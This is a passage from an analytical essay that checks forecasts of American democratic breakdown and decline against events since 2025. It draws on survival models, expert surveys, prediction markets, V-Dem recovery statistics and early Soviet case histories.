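Forecasts of American democracy have drawn on the historical record of other democracies, surveys of political scientists, and online forecasting platforms. Enough has happened since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 to compare these forecasts with events, but the result depends on whether they were forecasting breakdown or decline. A democracy breaks down when voters can no longer remove the government in a competitive election. It declines when its courts, legislature, press or elections get worse but voters keep that power. In the regulator example, abolition would be a breakdown, and the fall from 80 to 60 is a decline.

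### A risk of 1 in 2,500 a year

*Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman 2021; later version published in 2023) estimates how likely American democracy was to break down. It uses a survival model, which estimates the chance that a democracy that has lasted until a given year will fail during that year. The model multiplies a baseline risk, which can change with a democracy's age, by a factor for each of the country's characteristics, such as income per head, economic growth, past breakdowns, the politics of its neighbours and the previous year's democracy score.

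Polity, one of the projects that rate countries, scores them from −10 to 10 and counts 6 or more as a democracy. On its ratings, doubling a country's income cuts the risk by about a third, an extra percentage point of growth cuts it by 8%, and each past breakdown multiplies it by more than four. The United States is rich and has been a democracy for a long time, so its estimated risk is very low on every measure, but how low depends on the definition of failure:

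| What counts as failure | Estimated yearly risk for the US | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House stops rating the country "free" | 0.6% | 1 in 170 |
| V-Dem stops rating it a democracy | 0.07% | 1 in 1,400 |
| Its Polity score falls below 6 | 0.04% | 1 in 2,500 |
| The Lexical Index stops counting it as an electoral democracy | 0.00002% | 1 in 5 million |

The largest of these estimates is 30,000 times the smallest. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers seriously and uses them mainly to judge which comparisons make sense. Based on Polity's ratings, Germany's risk in 1932 was 115 times the American risk in 2018, and Chile's risk in 1972, the year before its coup, was 234 times as high. Dropping three variables that made no clear difference reduces these ratios to 62 and 154. Of the democracies that failed, Greece in 1949 had the lowest estimated risk, about five times the American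 risk.

The model is good at picking out fragile countries. Treisman re-estimated it on data up to 2017, and its list of the 20 electoral democracies most at risk included four of the seven that failed on V-Dem's ratings in 2019 and 2020. A simpler version, which used only income and the state's administrative capacity with data up to 1999, predicted 22 failures between 2000 and 2018, the actual number on Polity's ratings. On V-Dem's ratings it predicted 19, but there were 40. These tests mostly concern poor or young democracies, because those are the ones that fail, so they are weak evidence about a country like the United States.

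Treisman's model omits public support for democracy and politicians' respect for its norms because comparable data are scarce. Most of the remaining inputs hardly change when a president defies Congress or the courts. The exception is the previous year's democracy score. Treisman estimates that a fall of 0.2 in V-Dem's electoral score, which runs from 0 to 1, multiplies the risk by about 13. That would raise the annual American risk from 0.07% to about 0.9%.

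### What a record without failures allows

No democracy had failed with an income above about $26,000 per person or after more than 52 years, except through foreign occupation. The United States had an income of $55,000 per person and, by Polity's count, 218 years of democracy. The political scientist Andrew Little therefore concluded on Twitter in 2020 that the country would almost certainly not slide into dictatorship.

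But a record without failures does not mean the risk is zero. If the yearly risk is *f*, the chance that *N* country-years pass without a failure is (1 − *f*)ᴺ, by the earlier formula for how small risks add up. The highest risk that fits the record reasonably well makes this chance 5%, and is about 3/*N* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

*Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a blog post replying to Little, counted 1,076 country-years in democracies at least 50 years old and found no failures. The 3/*N* rule puts the upper limit on the risk of failure at 0.28% a year, and the post's slightly stricter test puts it at 0.34%. Treisman's Polity estimate of 0.04% is consistent with this record, but so is a risk seven times higher, which would add up to 7% over 25 years.

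The limit also depends on treating every country-year as independent. Consecutive years in one country usually share a leader, and a recession or war can hit many countries at once, so 1,076 country-years may hold only as much information as 100 to 500 independent ones. The post therefore estimates the risk at between 0.2% and 1% a year.

Even that is an average over ordinary and dangerous times. The 1,076 years amount to about 269 four-year terms, so the record is consistent with an average risk of up to 1.1% per term. If only one term in ten brings a leader who tries to stay in power unlawfully, and the other terms carry no risk, the record is consistent with a risk of up to 11% in each dangerous term. If only one term in fifty brings such a leader, the limit rises to more than 50%. The post makes a similar argument about 2020, when Trump would not commit to accepting the election result,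 and argues that plausible assumptions lead to 5%, 10% or more.

The count of zero also depends on whose classification is used. Polity's team rated the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020. Treisman rejects this as inconsistent with Polity's criteria, while conceding that a very rare event may have occurred. The highest income at which a democracy has failed can also change. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science site, Treisman reported that no democracy had failed above $22,000, but the later paper lists Hungary as failing in 2018 at $26,000.

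The blog post also disputes a much smaller estimate by the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who in 2020 put the chance that either side in the United States would not respect an election result at 1 in 1.8 million. The chance falls the more often a country's governments have lost elections and left office, and the United States has had the most such changes, with 22. According to the post, the figure probably comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond most of the data.

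A hypothetical example shows how sensitive such an extrapolation is to the assumed rate. Suppose the chance starts at 10% and falls by 40% with each change of government. After 22 changes it is about 1 in 760,000. If it falls by 30% each time instead, it is about 1 in 26,000. So few countries have had anything like 22 changes that it is hard to tell from the data which rate is right. Przeworski's forecast was also hard to score. Trump denied losing the 2020 election and a crowd of his supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but Joe Biden took office on schedule. Whether the event that Przeworski put at 1 in 1.8 million happened within months depends on whether "respect" means accepting a result or leaving office.

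*Why Democracies Survive*, by Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao, gives less extreme odds. It estimates that an average democracy with an income of $20,000 per person, excluding oil and similar rents, has a 97% chance of surviving 20 years, or a breakdown risk of about 0.15% a year. At $5,000 the chance of survival is 60%. The paper also tests whether backsliding, a decline at the hands of an elected government, predicts breakdown. Between 2000 and 2019, 30 periods of democracy had a marked decline, and eight of them ended in breakdown. Another 20 ended in breakdown without a marked decline beforehand, and 75 countries had neither. The breakdown rate was therefore about 27% with backsliding and 21% without it, so backsliding is a weak warning sign.

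That conclusion is open to dispute. Brownlee and Miao cite a V-Dem working paper in which more than two-thirds of backsliding democracies eventually broke down. Their own rate is lower, probably in part because a country that began to decline in 2016 had only three years to break down before their data ended. The essay's argument about wealth is more persuasive than its argument that decline is harmless.

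### Experts who ranked events well and overstated their chances

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, has surveyed colleagues at American universities since 2017, asking them to rate American democracy from 0 to 100 and to forecast specific events. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little and the group compare the forecasts with what happened. They found 69 possible events that would clearly be bad for democracy, such as election disputes that kill more than ten people, and whose outcomes were known. On average, 254 experts had forecast each one.

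The average probability was about 45%, but only 22% of the events happened. In the October 2024 survey the gap was wider, at 44% against 11%. Yet the experts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones:

| Median expert forecast | Number of events | Number that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 13 | 1 |
| Above 75% | 16 | 13 |

The middle row follows by subtraction, since 22% of 69 is 15. The only event with a forecast below 50% that happened was the indictment of Hunter Biden, the president's son.

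Individual forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.20, worse than the 0.17 of a base-rate forecast that gave every event a 22% chance. Taking the median of all the experts improved the score to 0.17. Little then estimated how often events at each forecast level actually happen and replaced the experts' forecasts with those rates. The two steps together lowered the score to 0.10. This probably overstates how well the correction works, because Little seems to have fitted it to the same 69 events used to score it.

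Specialists in American politics overstated the risks by almost 20 percentage points but did better than other political scientists, and people outside the field did worst. Experts who gave American democracy the lowest ratings also made the worst forecasts, barely better than answering 50% every time. It's unclear whether experts overestimate the chance of bad events in particular or of events in general, because the surveys included only nine neutral or positive events. Some of the predicted setbacks may not have happened because officials, lawyers and voters acted on the experts' warnings.

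### The second Trump term

Little's correction relies on past overestimates, so it has the same weakness as any forecasting model with a fixed average. If the country has moved into a regime where bad events happen more often, the correction will make forecasts too low.

Nine of the November 2024 forecasts were still open when Little corrected them, and several have since been settled. On his first day back in office, Trump pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the attack on the Capitol and told the Justice Department to drop the remaining cases. The experts had thought it very likely that the department would suspend at least one such prosecution, and the correction hardly changed their figure. They had also estimated the chance that the administration would fire tens of thousands of civil servants. It ordered mass layoffs, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026)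 puts departures from the federal government in 2025 at more than 300,000, including people who left voluntarily.

The correction did better on the Senate parliamentarian, the official who advises senators on their rules. The experts put the chance of her removal by June 2025 at 50%, the correction cut it to 14%, and she stayed. The experts put the chance that Trump would create a board to recommend the removal of generals at 70%, and the correction cut it to 41%. This forecast is hard to score because the administration removed senior Pentagon figures directly, which did not require a board. The forecasts on whether Trump will pardon himself or try to stay in office after January 2029 remain open.

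In a later survey, the correction made one forecast clearly less accurate. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) reports forecasts from early September 2025, including one that senior Justice Department officials would override normal procedures to pursue a prominent critic of the president before 2027. The corrected expert figure was 41%, equivalent to about 70% before correction. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers are scored on the accuracy of their forecasts, gave 67%. Later that month, Trump forced out a federal prosecutor who had resisted charging James Comey, the former FBI director, and the replacement obtained an indictment within days. A judge dismissed the indictment in November.

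Trump also sent National Guard troops to Memphis that autumn. The median of the expert, Metaculus and AI forecasts had put the chance of a deployment beyond Los Angeles and Washington at 68%. The government shutdown that autumn delayed official jobs figures. The experts had given an 80% chance, corrected to 65%, that the administration would alter or delay major economic data, but whether a delay caused by a shutdown counts depends on the question's wording. The survey also gave a 50% chance, corrected to 14%, that habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, would be suspended by the end of 2026, and a 65% chance, corrected to 30%, that Trump would use the Insurrection Act by then.

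These few outcomes are too closely connected to show that the correction has stopped working. They do suggest that experts' forecasts need almost no correction when they call an event very likely, as was also true before 2025.

The AI forecasts came from the start-up Mantic, whose system had placed eighth among more than 550 people and programs in a Metaculus competition. Its probabilities were mostly lower than anyone else's. For example, it gave a 7% chance that the government would imprison a citizen abroad, compared with 41% for the corrected experts and 23% for Metaculus. Mantic's system repeatedly cited historical precedent in its explanations, so its forecasts share the strengths and weaknesses of Treisman's method.

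### Nine questions that hardly moved

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, followed nine questions for five months. Polymarket users bet real money, Manifold users bet play money, and Metaculus users don't bet.

| Question | Platform | 8 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US still a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term | Manifold | 69% | 40% |
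| *The Economist* stops classing the US as a democracy before 2030 | Metaculus | 25% | 17% |
| End of democracy "as we know it" | Manifold | 26% | 23% |
| Trump attempts a third term (question from before the 2024 election) | Manifold | 23% | 20% |
| Trump seriously attempts a third term | Manifold | 15% | 18% |
| Civil war before 2030 | Manifold | 13% | 8% |
| Civil war before 2031 | Metaculus | 3% | 3% |
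| Trump keeps executive power past 2028 | Metaculus | 3% | 3% |
| Trump wins the 2028 election | Polymarket | 3% | 2% |

The median change, up or down, was 3 percentage points. The post contrasts this with a 14-point fall in Bright Line Watch's expert rating and concludes that the platforms are too slow to register democratic decline.

The post's main explanation is that long bets lock up money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if Trump has left office by January 2029, and everyone is certain he will have. With three years to go and savings accounts paying 4%, the contract is worth only 89 cents today. Nobody gains by paying more, so the market can show an 11% chance of something everyone is certain won't happen. The post cites a study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen of 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former betting site, which found errors of about 5 to 11 points in markets with more than 100 days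 to run.

Commenters found several problems with the post. The argument about interest does not apply to Metaculus, where nobody stakes money, and applies weakly at best to Manifold, which for a long time lent users play money. Only one of the nine questions was on Polymarket, which has paid 4% a year on some long-term positions since September 2025. Page and Clemen found that locked-up money raises the price of unlikely events, so it would make markets overstate the risk of dictatorship, not understate it as the post claims. One commenter said that the "end of democracy" question was in the 40s in October, not the 20s. That would make its fall much larger, but the median change would still be 3 points.

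The comparison with the experts fails because the entire 14-point drop in their rating, from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, came before the first platform figure. By September 2025 the rating was 54, statistically unchanged since April. A 14-point fall on a scale of quality also isn't equivalent to a 14-point change in a probability.

A steady forecast is not necessarily a bad one. Forecasts should move in response to unexpected news, and by October 2025 forecasters had already seen nine months of the second term. Forecasts became more optimistic on five of the nine questions and more pessimistic on two. The biggest move was on whether the country would still be a liberal democracy, though according to the post, a proposed change in the question's wording caused an 18-point drop. Most of the questions run to 2028 or later, so nobody can yet calculate Brier scores for them.

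### V-Dem's verdict and the midterms

In March 2026 Nord and colleagues removed the United States from V-Dem's list of liberal democracies, where it had been for more than 50 years. V-Dem defines a liberal democracy as a country with free and fair elections, effective checks on the government, equal civil liberties and the rule of law. The US score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell 24%, from about 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. This was the largest one-year drop in American data going back to 1789, and it moved the country from 20th to 51st place out of 179.

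The score had already fallen from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term, and by 2023 it was back at 0.79. A forecaster in 2023 could have seen this as ordinary mean reversion, with half the loss recovered in three years. The second fall was three times as large as the recovery. The largest drop in 2025 was in the score for Congress's ability to restrain the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the equivalent score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

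V-Dem still counts the United States as an electoral democracy, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) points out. But V-Dem's experts reassess the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still used their favourable view of the 2024 vote. Nord and colleagues therefore called the 2026 midterms decisive. Other scholars reached a judgment before the midterms, including Steven Levitsky, who described the American system as a type of authoritarianism, although he and Lucan Way had earlier complained of their field's extreme pessimism.

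ODIHR, the election-observing office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, did not observe the 2026 midterms. It said in September that the United States had not invited it, which had not happened since it began observing American federal elections in 2002 (ODIHR, 2026). The White House responded that Americans can oversee their own elections, according to *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms* (Heilprin, 2026). ODIHR therefore has no new report to compare directly with its *United States Mid-Term Elections Competitive, but Polarized* (2022), which called the previous midterms professionally managed but reported threats against election workers.

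Domestic accounts of the voting in November were mostly reassuring. *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (Wang and Parks, 2026) reported no major disruptions from interference by the administration. *After months of anxiety over Trump administration's tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026) described the usual small glitches. In *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (2026), the election security group Verified Voting credited preparation. If the group is right, the warnings of interference may have helped to prevent it.

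A quiet election day does not settle whether the midterms were fair. *Voting Experts Feared "Chaos" on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026) reported that in the months before the vote, the administration had threatened to prosecute election officials, send agents to polling places and seize voting machines. It also reported that election lawyers still feared aggressive challenges to the results. On the eve of the vote, *USA* (2026), by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, described an uneven contest, citing partisan redrawing of districts after the weakening of the Voting Rights Act, error-prone citizenship checks and attempts to restrict postal voting. V-Dem's next annual scores will be the first to include the midterms.

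### Breakdown and decline

Events so far favour the low forecasts of breakdown, but only slightly. A country with Treisman's 0.04% yearly risk would almost certainly avoid breakdown for two years, and one with a 5% yearly risk would do so about 90% of the time. Two years without a breakdown therefore raise the odds of the first estimate relative to the second by a factor of only about 1.1. The platforms' 3% forecast that Trump will keep power past 2028 will be easier to judge in 2029, but even then one outcome can't show whether 3% was a better estimate than 10%.

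The methods differ in how they assess decline. Bright Line Watch's experts lowered their rating of the country within three months of the 2024 election result becoming known, about a year before V-Dem did. The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on the judgement of political scientists, and scholars dispute how far such ratings reflect the raters' mood. On the platforms, forecasts on the question about liberal democracy changed substantially, while those on civil war and a third term barely changed. The forum post interpreted this stability as a failure to notice decline, but most of its questions were about something closer to breakdown.

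One of the models in Treisman's 2021 paper defined failure as losing V-Dem's liberal status, and Treisman judged the American risk extremely low on that measure too. At the time, the richest country to have lost the status was Poland in 2016, with an income of $25,000 per person, and the country that had held it longest before losing it was Portugal, which lost it in 2020 after 44 years. The United States lost it in 2025, with more than twice Poland's income per person and after more than 50 years.

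## How often countries recover after democratic decline

About a hundred declines have begun in democracies since 1900, and a forecaster can use them to estimate the chance that a country like the United States will recover. Most of the evidence comes from one dataset, Episodes of Regime Transformation, which researchers built from V-Dem's ratings. Depending on the analysis, it appears to show that 70% of declines reverse or that only 10% of recoveries last.

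### How the dataset dates a decline

The dataset uses V-Dem's 0-to-1 electoral democracy index, which covers elections, voting rights and the freedoms of speech and association. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, set out the rules. An episode of autocratization starts when the score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends in the last year of falling before one of these things happens:

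- the score rises by 0.03 or more in a single year
- the score rises by 0.10 in total over five years
- the score goes five years in a row without changing by as much as 0.01

Suppose a country scores 0.70, 0.68, 0.63, 0.57, 0.57 and 0.61 in successive years. The fall totals 0.13, which is enough to count as an episode of decline. The rise of 0.04 in the sixth year closes the episode, but the dataset records the fourth year as its end, because that is when the score last fell. If the score had dropped only to 0.62, the fall would have counted as ordinary fluctuation.

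A U-turn is an episode of autocratization closely followed by, and linked to, renewed democratization. In practice, a country's democracy score must begin to rise within five years of its last fall, and the rise must also total at least 0.10. Nord and colleagues assume that episodes this close together are linked, rather than checking each case. They call the five-year limit arbitrary but reasonable, since most countries hold an election within that time.

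The army seized power in Argentina in 1966 and again in 1976, and each time military rule lasted about seven years. The dataset counts the first recovery as a U-turn because the country's democracy score began to rise five years after it had stopped falling. It excludes the second because the gap was six years, which is over the five-year limit. Chile's return to democracy after seventeen years under Augusto Pinochet doesn't count either. The dataset's recovery rates therefore describe quick recoveries, and they are too low for someone asking whether a country will be a democracy again in twenty years.

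### Half of all declines

In a presentation of the data up to 2023, Nord counted 102 U-turns among 198 episodes since 1900, or 52%. The 2024 paper, with data up to 2022, had found 98 among 204, or 48%. The number of episodes fell despite the extra year of data because V-Dem recalculates all its scores annually, and an old decline can drop below the threshold for an episode.

The 2024 paper also reports that 91 of the 98 reversals (93%) restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy. Those 91 make up 45% of the 204 declines. In 68 reversals, the final score was within 0.10 of the starting score, so a country counted as "restored" could still be almost 0.10 below where it began. The final score was more than 0.10 higher in 23 reversals and more than 0.10 lower in seven. On average, the score fell by 0.24 in about three years, stayed low for more than two, and then rose by 0.27 in almost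 four.

Of the 98 reversals, 54 began in countries that were already autocracies. Others occurred in European democracies, such as Denmark, that Germany occupied in the Second World War and that recovered after liberation. These cases provide little evidence about whether a country recovers after an elected government weakens its own courts.

V-Dem Institute's *U-turns*, a policy brief from January 2025, looks only at the 99 declines that began in democracies. It says that roughly 80% led to breakdown, that 11% stopped short of it, and that 46% were reversed after it. The first two figures do not add up to 100% because they seem to use different totals. Fifteen of the 99 declines had not finished. Of the other 84, nine stopped short, which is 11%, so the remaining 75, or 89%, ended in breakdown. The 46% also fits a total of 84:

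| Declines that began in democracies, 1900–2023 | Number | Share of finished declines |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped short of breakdown | 9 | 11% |
| Broke down, then recovered in a U-turn | 39 | 46% |
| Broke down, with no U-turn | 36 | 43% |
| Not yet finished | 15 | – |

A breakdown rate of 89% is hard to reconcile with the 27% that *Why Democracies Survive* found among backsliding democracies. Kaufman also thinks that far more declines stop short of outright reversion than end in it. Coups explain part of the difference, because V-Dem's dataset counts a coup against a healthy democracy as a decline that ended in breakdown, whereas the 27% excludes the 20 breakdowns without earlier backsliding. Adding them raises the rate to 28 in 50, or 56%.

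The threshold probably explains some of the rest. The line between democracy and autocracy is at about 0.5 on the index, so a weak democracy that starts at 0.58 and falls by 0.10, the minimum for an episode, has usually already crossed it. A democracy that starts at 0.85 has to fall by about 0.35. The 89% is therefore a poor guide to the prospects of a strong democracy in its first years of decline.

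### Declines that have not finished

Nord and colleagues report the best-known recovery rate, 70% since the mid-1990s. In that period, 32 of 46 finished declines became U-turns, compared with 66 of 158 (42%) before then. But another 40 declines had not finished by the end of 2022, and leaving them out biases the recent rate upwards.

Recovery rates calculated only from finished declines can be too high at first, because recoveries are recorded sooner than failures to recover. A sharp rise ends a decline within a year, while a country stuck at a low level counts as unfinished until five flat years have passed. Suppose 100 declines all hit bottom in 2018, then 50 countries improve by 0.05 a year and 50 stay flat. By 2020 the first 50 have gained 0.10 and count as U-turns, while the other 50 are still unfinished. The recovery rate among finished declines would be 100% in 2020 and 50% in 2023.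 The flat countries cannot become U-turns later, because the window for a linked recovery closes when their episodes end.

In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord and colleagues removed 11 countries from the list of those in decline, but only four (Gabon, Lebanon, Mauritius and South Korea) left because they had clearly improved. Mauritius, whose score stopped falling in 2023, left after one election. Comoros, whose score stopped falling in 2020, left at the same time, after five years stuck at a low level.

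If none of the 40 unfinished declines ends in a U-turn, the rate since the mid-1990s is 32 out of 86, or 37%, and if all of them do, it is 84%. The 2024 paper projects that about 28 of the 40 will recover if the trend continues, but this projection uses the 70% rate, which is inflated because it leaves out those 40 cases.

Five recoveries among the 40 would be enough to lift the recent rate above the earlier 42%. Brazil, Poland, Botswana, Guatemala and Mauritius all began to improve after 2022 and now appear on V-Dem's list of U-turns. Quick recoveries are therefore probably at least as common as they used to be, though 70% is likely too high.

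The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score* reported that, according to V-Dem, 70% of countries becoming more autocratic had reversed the process, and presented this as good news for the United States. The article omits the period covered and the unfinished cases. Many of the 46 declines behind the figure also began in autocracies.

### Recoveries that did not last

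A country can complete a U-turn and start to decline again the next year. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) argue in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that this now usually happens. They start with the 68 U-turns in the 2024 data that returned a country to roughly its old level. Of these, 36 began and ended below 0.5 on the index, the threshold for democracy. Two more began above it and ended below it.

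The study counts a recovery that ended in democracy as enduring if the country's score fell by no more than 0.05 in the next five years. By that test, 81.8% of such recoveries before 1994 endured, compared with only two (10.5%) since then.

The essay's counts do not match these percentages. It gives 19 recoveries before 1994 and 21 after, but 81.8% is 9 out of 11 and 10.5% is 2 out of 19. The smaller counts are probably right, because 11 and 19 add up to 30, which is also the number of U-turns left after subtracting the 38 that ended below the line from the total of 68.

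A second problem is that the data stop in 2022. Bianchi and colleagues say in a note that five of the recent recoveries ended that year and cannot be judged, yet they count those five as failures in their headline figure of nearly 90% failing. Without those five, 2 out of 14 recoveries lasted, or 14%. If all five lasted, the rate would be 7 out of 19, or 37%. Recoveries that ended between 2018 and 2021 also had less than five years of follow-up. Under the dataset's rules, a plateau takes five years to confirm, so a rise can be recorded as finished sooner only if the score drops again. The missing data therefore make recent recoveries look less durable, and they also make recent declines look more reversible.

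The test is strict about small declines but lenient about how long gains must last. The allowed fall of 0.05 is half the minimum change that the dataset classifies as substantial. A country that climbed from 0.40 to 0.65 and slipped to 0.59 would fail, although it had kept three-quarters of its gain. The five-year period also starts when the score is at its peak, in the last year of rising. That peak is likely to be partly due to chance, so regression to the mean alone would use up some of the allowance. But the test covers only five years, and Mali and Malawi, the only two recent successes, both dropped below the democratic line in the sixth.

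Even so, recovered democracies seem unusually fragile. The V-Dem brief says that 54% of democracies have had no backsliding since 1994, which would imply about a 10% chance of backsliding in any five years if the risk were constant. The comparison is rough because V-Dem's threshold for a decline is twice as high as the essay's, but that difference seems unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and 86%.

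Another test, which doesn't depend on the essay's choices, is to follow the eight countries that V-Dem researchers held up in 2023 as examples of successful reversal. Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* lists them as Bolivia, Ecuador, the Maldives, Moldova, North Macedonia, Slovenia, South Korea and Zambia. By the end of 2025, Moldova and Slovenia were back among the countries in decline, Ecuador was close to joining them, the Maldives had slipped, and Zambia had fallen to just below the threshold for democracy. Some slippage was to be expected because the researchers had picked countries that had just improved, but five out of eight in about three years is a lot.

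### Why recoveries fail

Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons. One is that people and laws from the autocratic period stay in place. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena defeated President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015 and promised to limit presidential power, but Rajapaksa's loyalists still ran many of the institutions that needed reform. A new government removes such people slowly if it follows the rules, and further damages the rule of law if it breaks them.

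The new leaders may also want to keep the powers they inherit, because opposition coalitions include people who mainly want office as well as committed democrats. In Sri Lanka, President Sirisena dismissed the prime minister in 2018 and tried to replace him with Rajapaksa. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed, won the presidency in 2021 and decriminalised criticism of the president. His government later kept opposition parties from organising and passed intrusive cybercrime laws.

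Finally, international support for democracy has weakened. Western governments and international bodies were spending more than $10 billion a year on democracy assistance by 2015, but have since cut it substantially. They also criticise rigged elections less, for fear of pushing the governments that rig them towards China or Russia, which offer money without democratic conditions.

The essay's examples make these mechanisms believable, but it includes no check of whether lasting recoveries lacked them. Generals and dictators left loyalists behind before 1994 too, and new leaders were presumably no less fond of power. Of these mechanisms, only the international setting clearly changed, so it is the best candidate to explain the drop from 82% to 10%. The mix of cases also changed. The earlier recoveries include the Netherlands after the German occupation, where the occupiers who caused the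 decline had left.

A country can still recover after an earlier recovery fails. Sri Lanka, one of the essay's main examples, elected Rajapaksa's brother in 2019, but mass protests drove him out in 2022, and by 2025 the country had the highest democracy score in its history. A forecast based on the essay in 2019 would have been right until 2022 but wrong by 2025.

### A hundred declining democracies

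The two sets of figures answer successive questions, whether a democracy comes back and whether it then holds its level. Suppose that 100 democracies go into decline. Applying the V-Dem brief's rates first, and the essay's rates to the countries that come back, gives this:

| Of 100 democracies in decline | Rates since 1900 | Rates since 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop short of breakdown | 11 | 16 |
| Break down and do not recover quickly | 43 | 39 |
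| Break down and recover in a U-turn | 46 | 45 |
| Recover and then hold their level for five years | 17 | 5 |

Cases in the last row are also counted in the row above it. The figures can therefore support optimism, since 61 of the 100 either avoided breakdown or came back from it, or pessimism, since only 5 of the 84 that broke down made a lasting recovery. With the rates since 1994, counting the essay's five undecided cases could raise that 5 to as many as 17.

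The calculation joins samples that do not match:

- The brief covers data to 2023 and the essay data to 2022, from different versions of the dataset.
- The brief's rates leave out 15 unfinished declines, all of them since 1994.
- The essay counts only countries that returned to about their old level, while the brief's U-turns also include those that ended up much more or much less democratic.
- Some of the essay's U-turns never involved a breakdown. South Korea's decline from 2008 is one, and the brief puts it among the cases that stopped short.
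- Nobody has measured how long the 16 that stopped short held on. In January 2025 the brief named the United States as a recent example of this group, just as its second decline was beginning.

The brief also gives 42% for U-turns since 1994, but its counts imply 45%. Nord's presentation divides declines in the last 30 years into 11% that avoided breakdown, 54% that bounced back and 35% that became stable autocracies. These figures seem to combine a share of all declines since 1900 with a share of breakdowns since 1994, so they make bouncing back look more likely than it was.

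Timing also affects the odds of recovery. According to the V-Dem Institute, countries that recovered halted their decline about four years after it began, on average, and reversed it within about six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down after more than a decade of decline has returned to its previous level. The five-year limit on U-turns excludes slow recoveries, which exaggerates the advantage of acting early. Still, the pattern fits the idea that damage becomes harder to undo the longer it lasts.

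### Whether the raters are too gloomy

All these rates depend on expert judgement, which Little and Meng argued in 2024 may have exaggerated the worldwide decline. They looked at countable measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence that democracy had worsened over the previous decade. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic as talk of democratic backsliding spread. Levitsky and Way's complaint about their field in *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* is consistent with this explanation, since scholars supply many of V-Dem's ratings. Little and Meng accept that leaders may be weakening democracy in subtle ways that countable measures miss.

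V-Dem's researchers replied that countable measures have their own biases, and that a government can tilt an election without increasing its margin of victory. They also tested for growing pessimism among their experts and reported little sign of it. They had registered the tests in advance, so they could not pick a favourable analysis after seeing the results. That makes the reply more convincing, although V-Dem was judging its own data. The tests don't rule out a small drift toward pessimism, which would be enough to matter here.

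Suppose every expert becomes slightly stricter each year, so that scores drift down by 0.01 a year while nothing real changes. The essay's test allows a recovered democracy's score to fall by 0.05, so after five years the drift alone would reach that limit, and any real decline would make the country fail. A real improvement of 0.12 over five years would appear as 0.07, too small to count as a U-turn. After ten years, a stable country could enter the dataset as a decline that never reverses. Growing strictness would make recoveries look rarer and less durable than they are, and it could account for part of the gap between the periods before and after 1994.

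Experts could also overreact to who is in power. Suppose a country's true score dips from 0.65 to 0.60 under a strongman and then returns, but experts rate the low point at 0.52. The dataset would then record a U-turn, a decline followed by a recovery, when the true change was small. This would make recoveries look more common. So even if Little and Meng are right that experts overstate decline, the true recovery rate could be higher or lower than V-Dem's, depending on whether experts stop underrating a country when its government changes.

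### The count in 2026

*Democracy Report 2026* counts 44 countries in democratic decline at the end of 2025 and 18 becoming more democratic. The number in decline has fallen from a record 50 in 2021, but some countries, including Russia and Türkiye, left the list because they had settled into autocracy. Later data may also raise the 2025 count, as they did for 2021.

Ten of the 18 improving countries are U-turns, recovering from a recent decline. They include Benin and Thailand, which are still autocracies. Of the 44 declining countries, 20 are what V-Dem calls bell-turns, meaning they started to decline within five years of becoming more democratic. Bell-turns are therefore twice as common as U-turns.

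Of the 44 countries in decline, 28 were democracies when it began, and 15 of those have already broken down. Eight of the remaining 13 joined the list in the last two years. Five of the newest cases, including the United States, started as liberal democracies, whereas 21 of 32 recent U-turns began in electoral democracies, which have weaker checks on the government. There are few past cases for estimating how a decline that starts in a liberal democracy usually ends.

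## Case histories: the Soviet Union, Russia, Poland and Hungary

Recovery rates show how past declines ended, but not what well-informed people expected. Forecasts made at the time survive for the Soviet Union, Russia, Poland and Hungary, and they were wrong in different directions. Western observers expected the Soviet system to last and Russia's new democracy to overcome its problems. Soon after the Polish election of 2023, European officials treated the damage to the courts as mostly repaired. Many experts on Hungary doubted that voters could remove Viktor Orbán.

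### The Soviet Union, 1985–91

In the winter of 1982–83 Seweryn Bialer and Joan Afferica, two specialists on Russia, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the Soviet Union would not be in a true systemic crisis at any time in the next decade, because it had large unused reserves of stability. Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in March 1985 and tried to repair the system. For several years Western experts argued mostly about whether hard-liners would let him. Either way they expected the state to survive, but it ceased to exist in December 1991.

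American intelligence agencies were gloomier than most scholars, and their forecasts darkened every year:

| Date | Document | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | *The Soviet System in Crisis* | The leadership would probably stay on its course for two more years. The CIA's head of analysis dissented and expected much more upheaval |
| November 1990 | *The Deepening Crisis in the USSR* | About even odds of further decline short of anarchy within a year, and at most one in five each for anarchy, military intervention and improvement |
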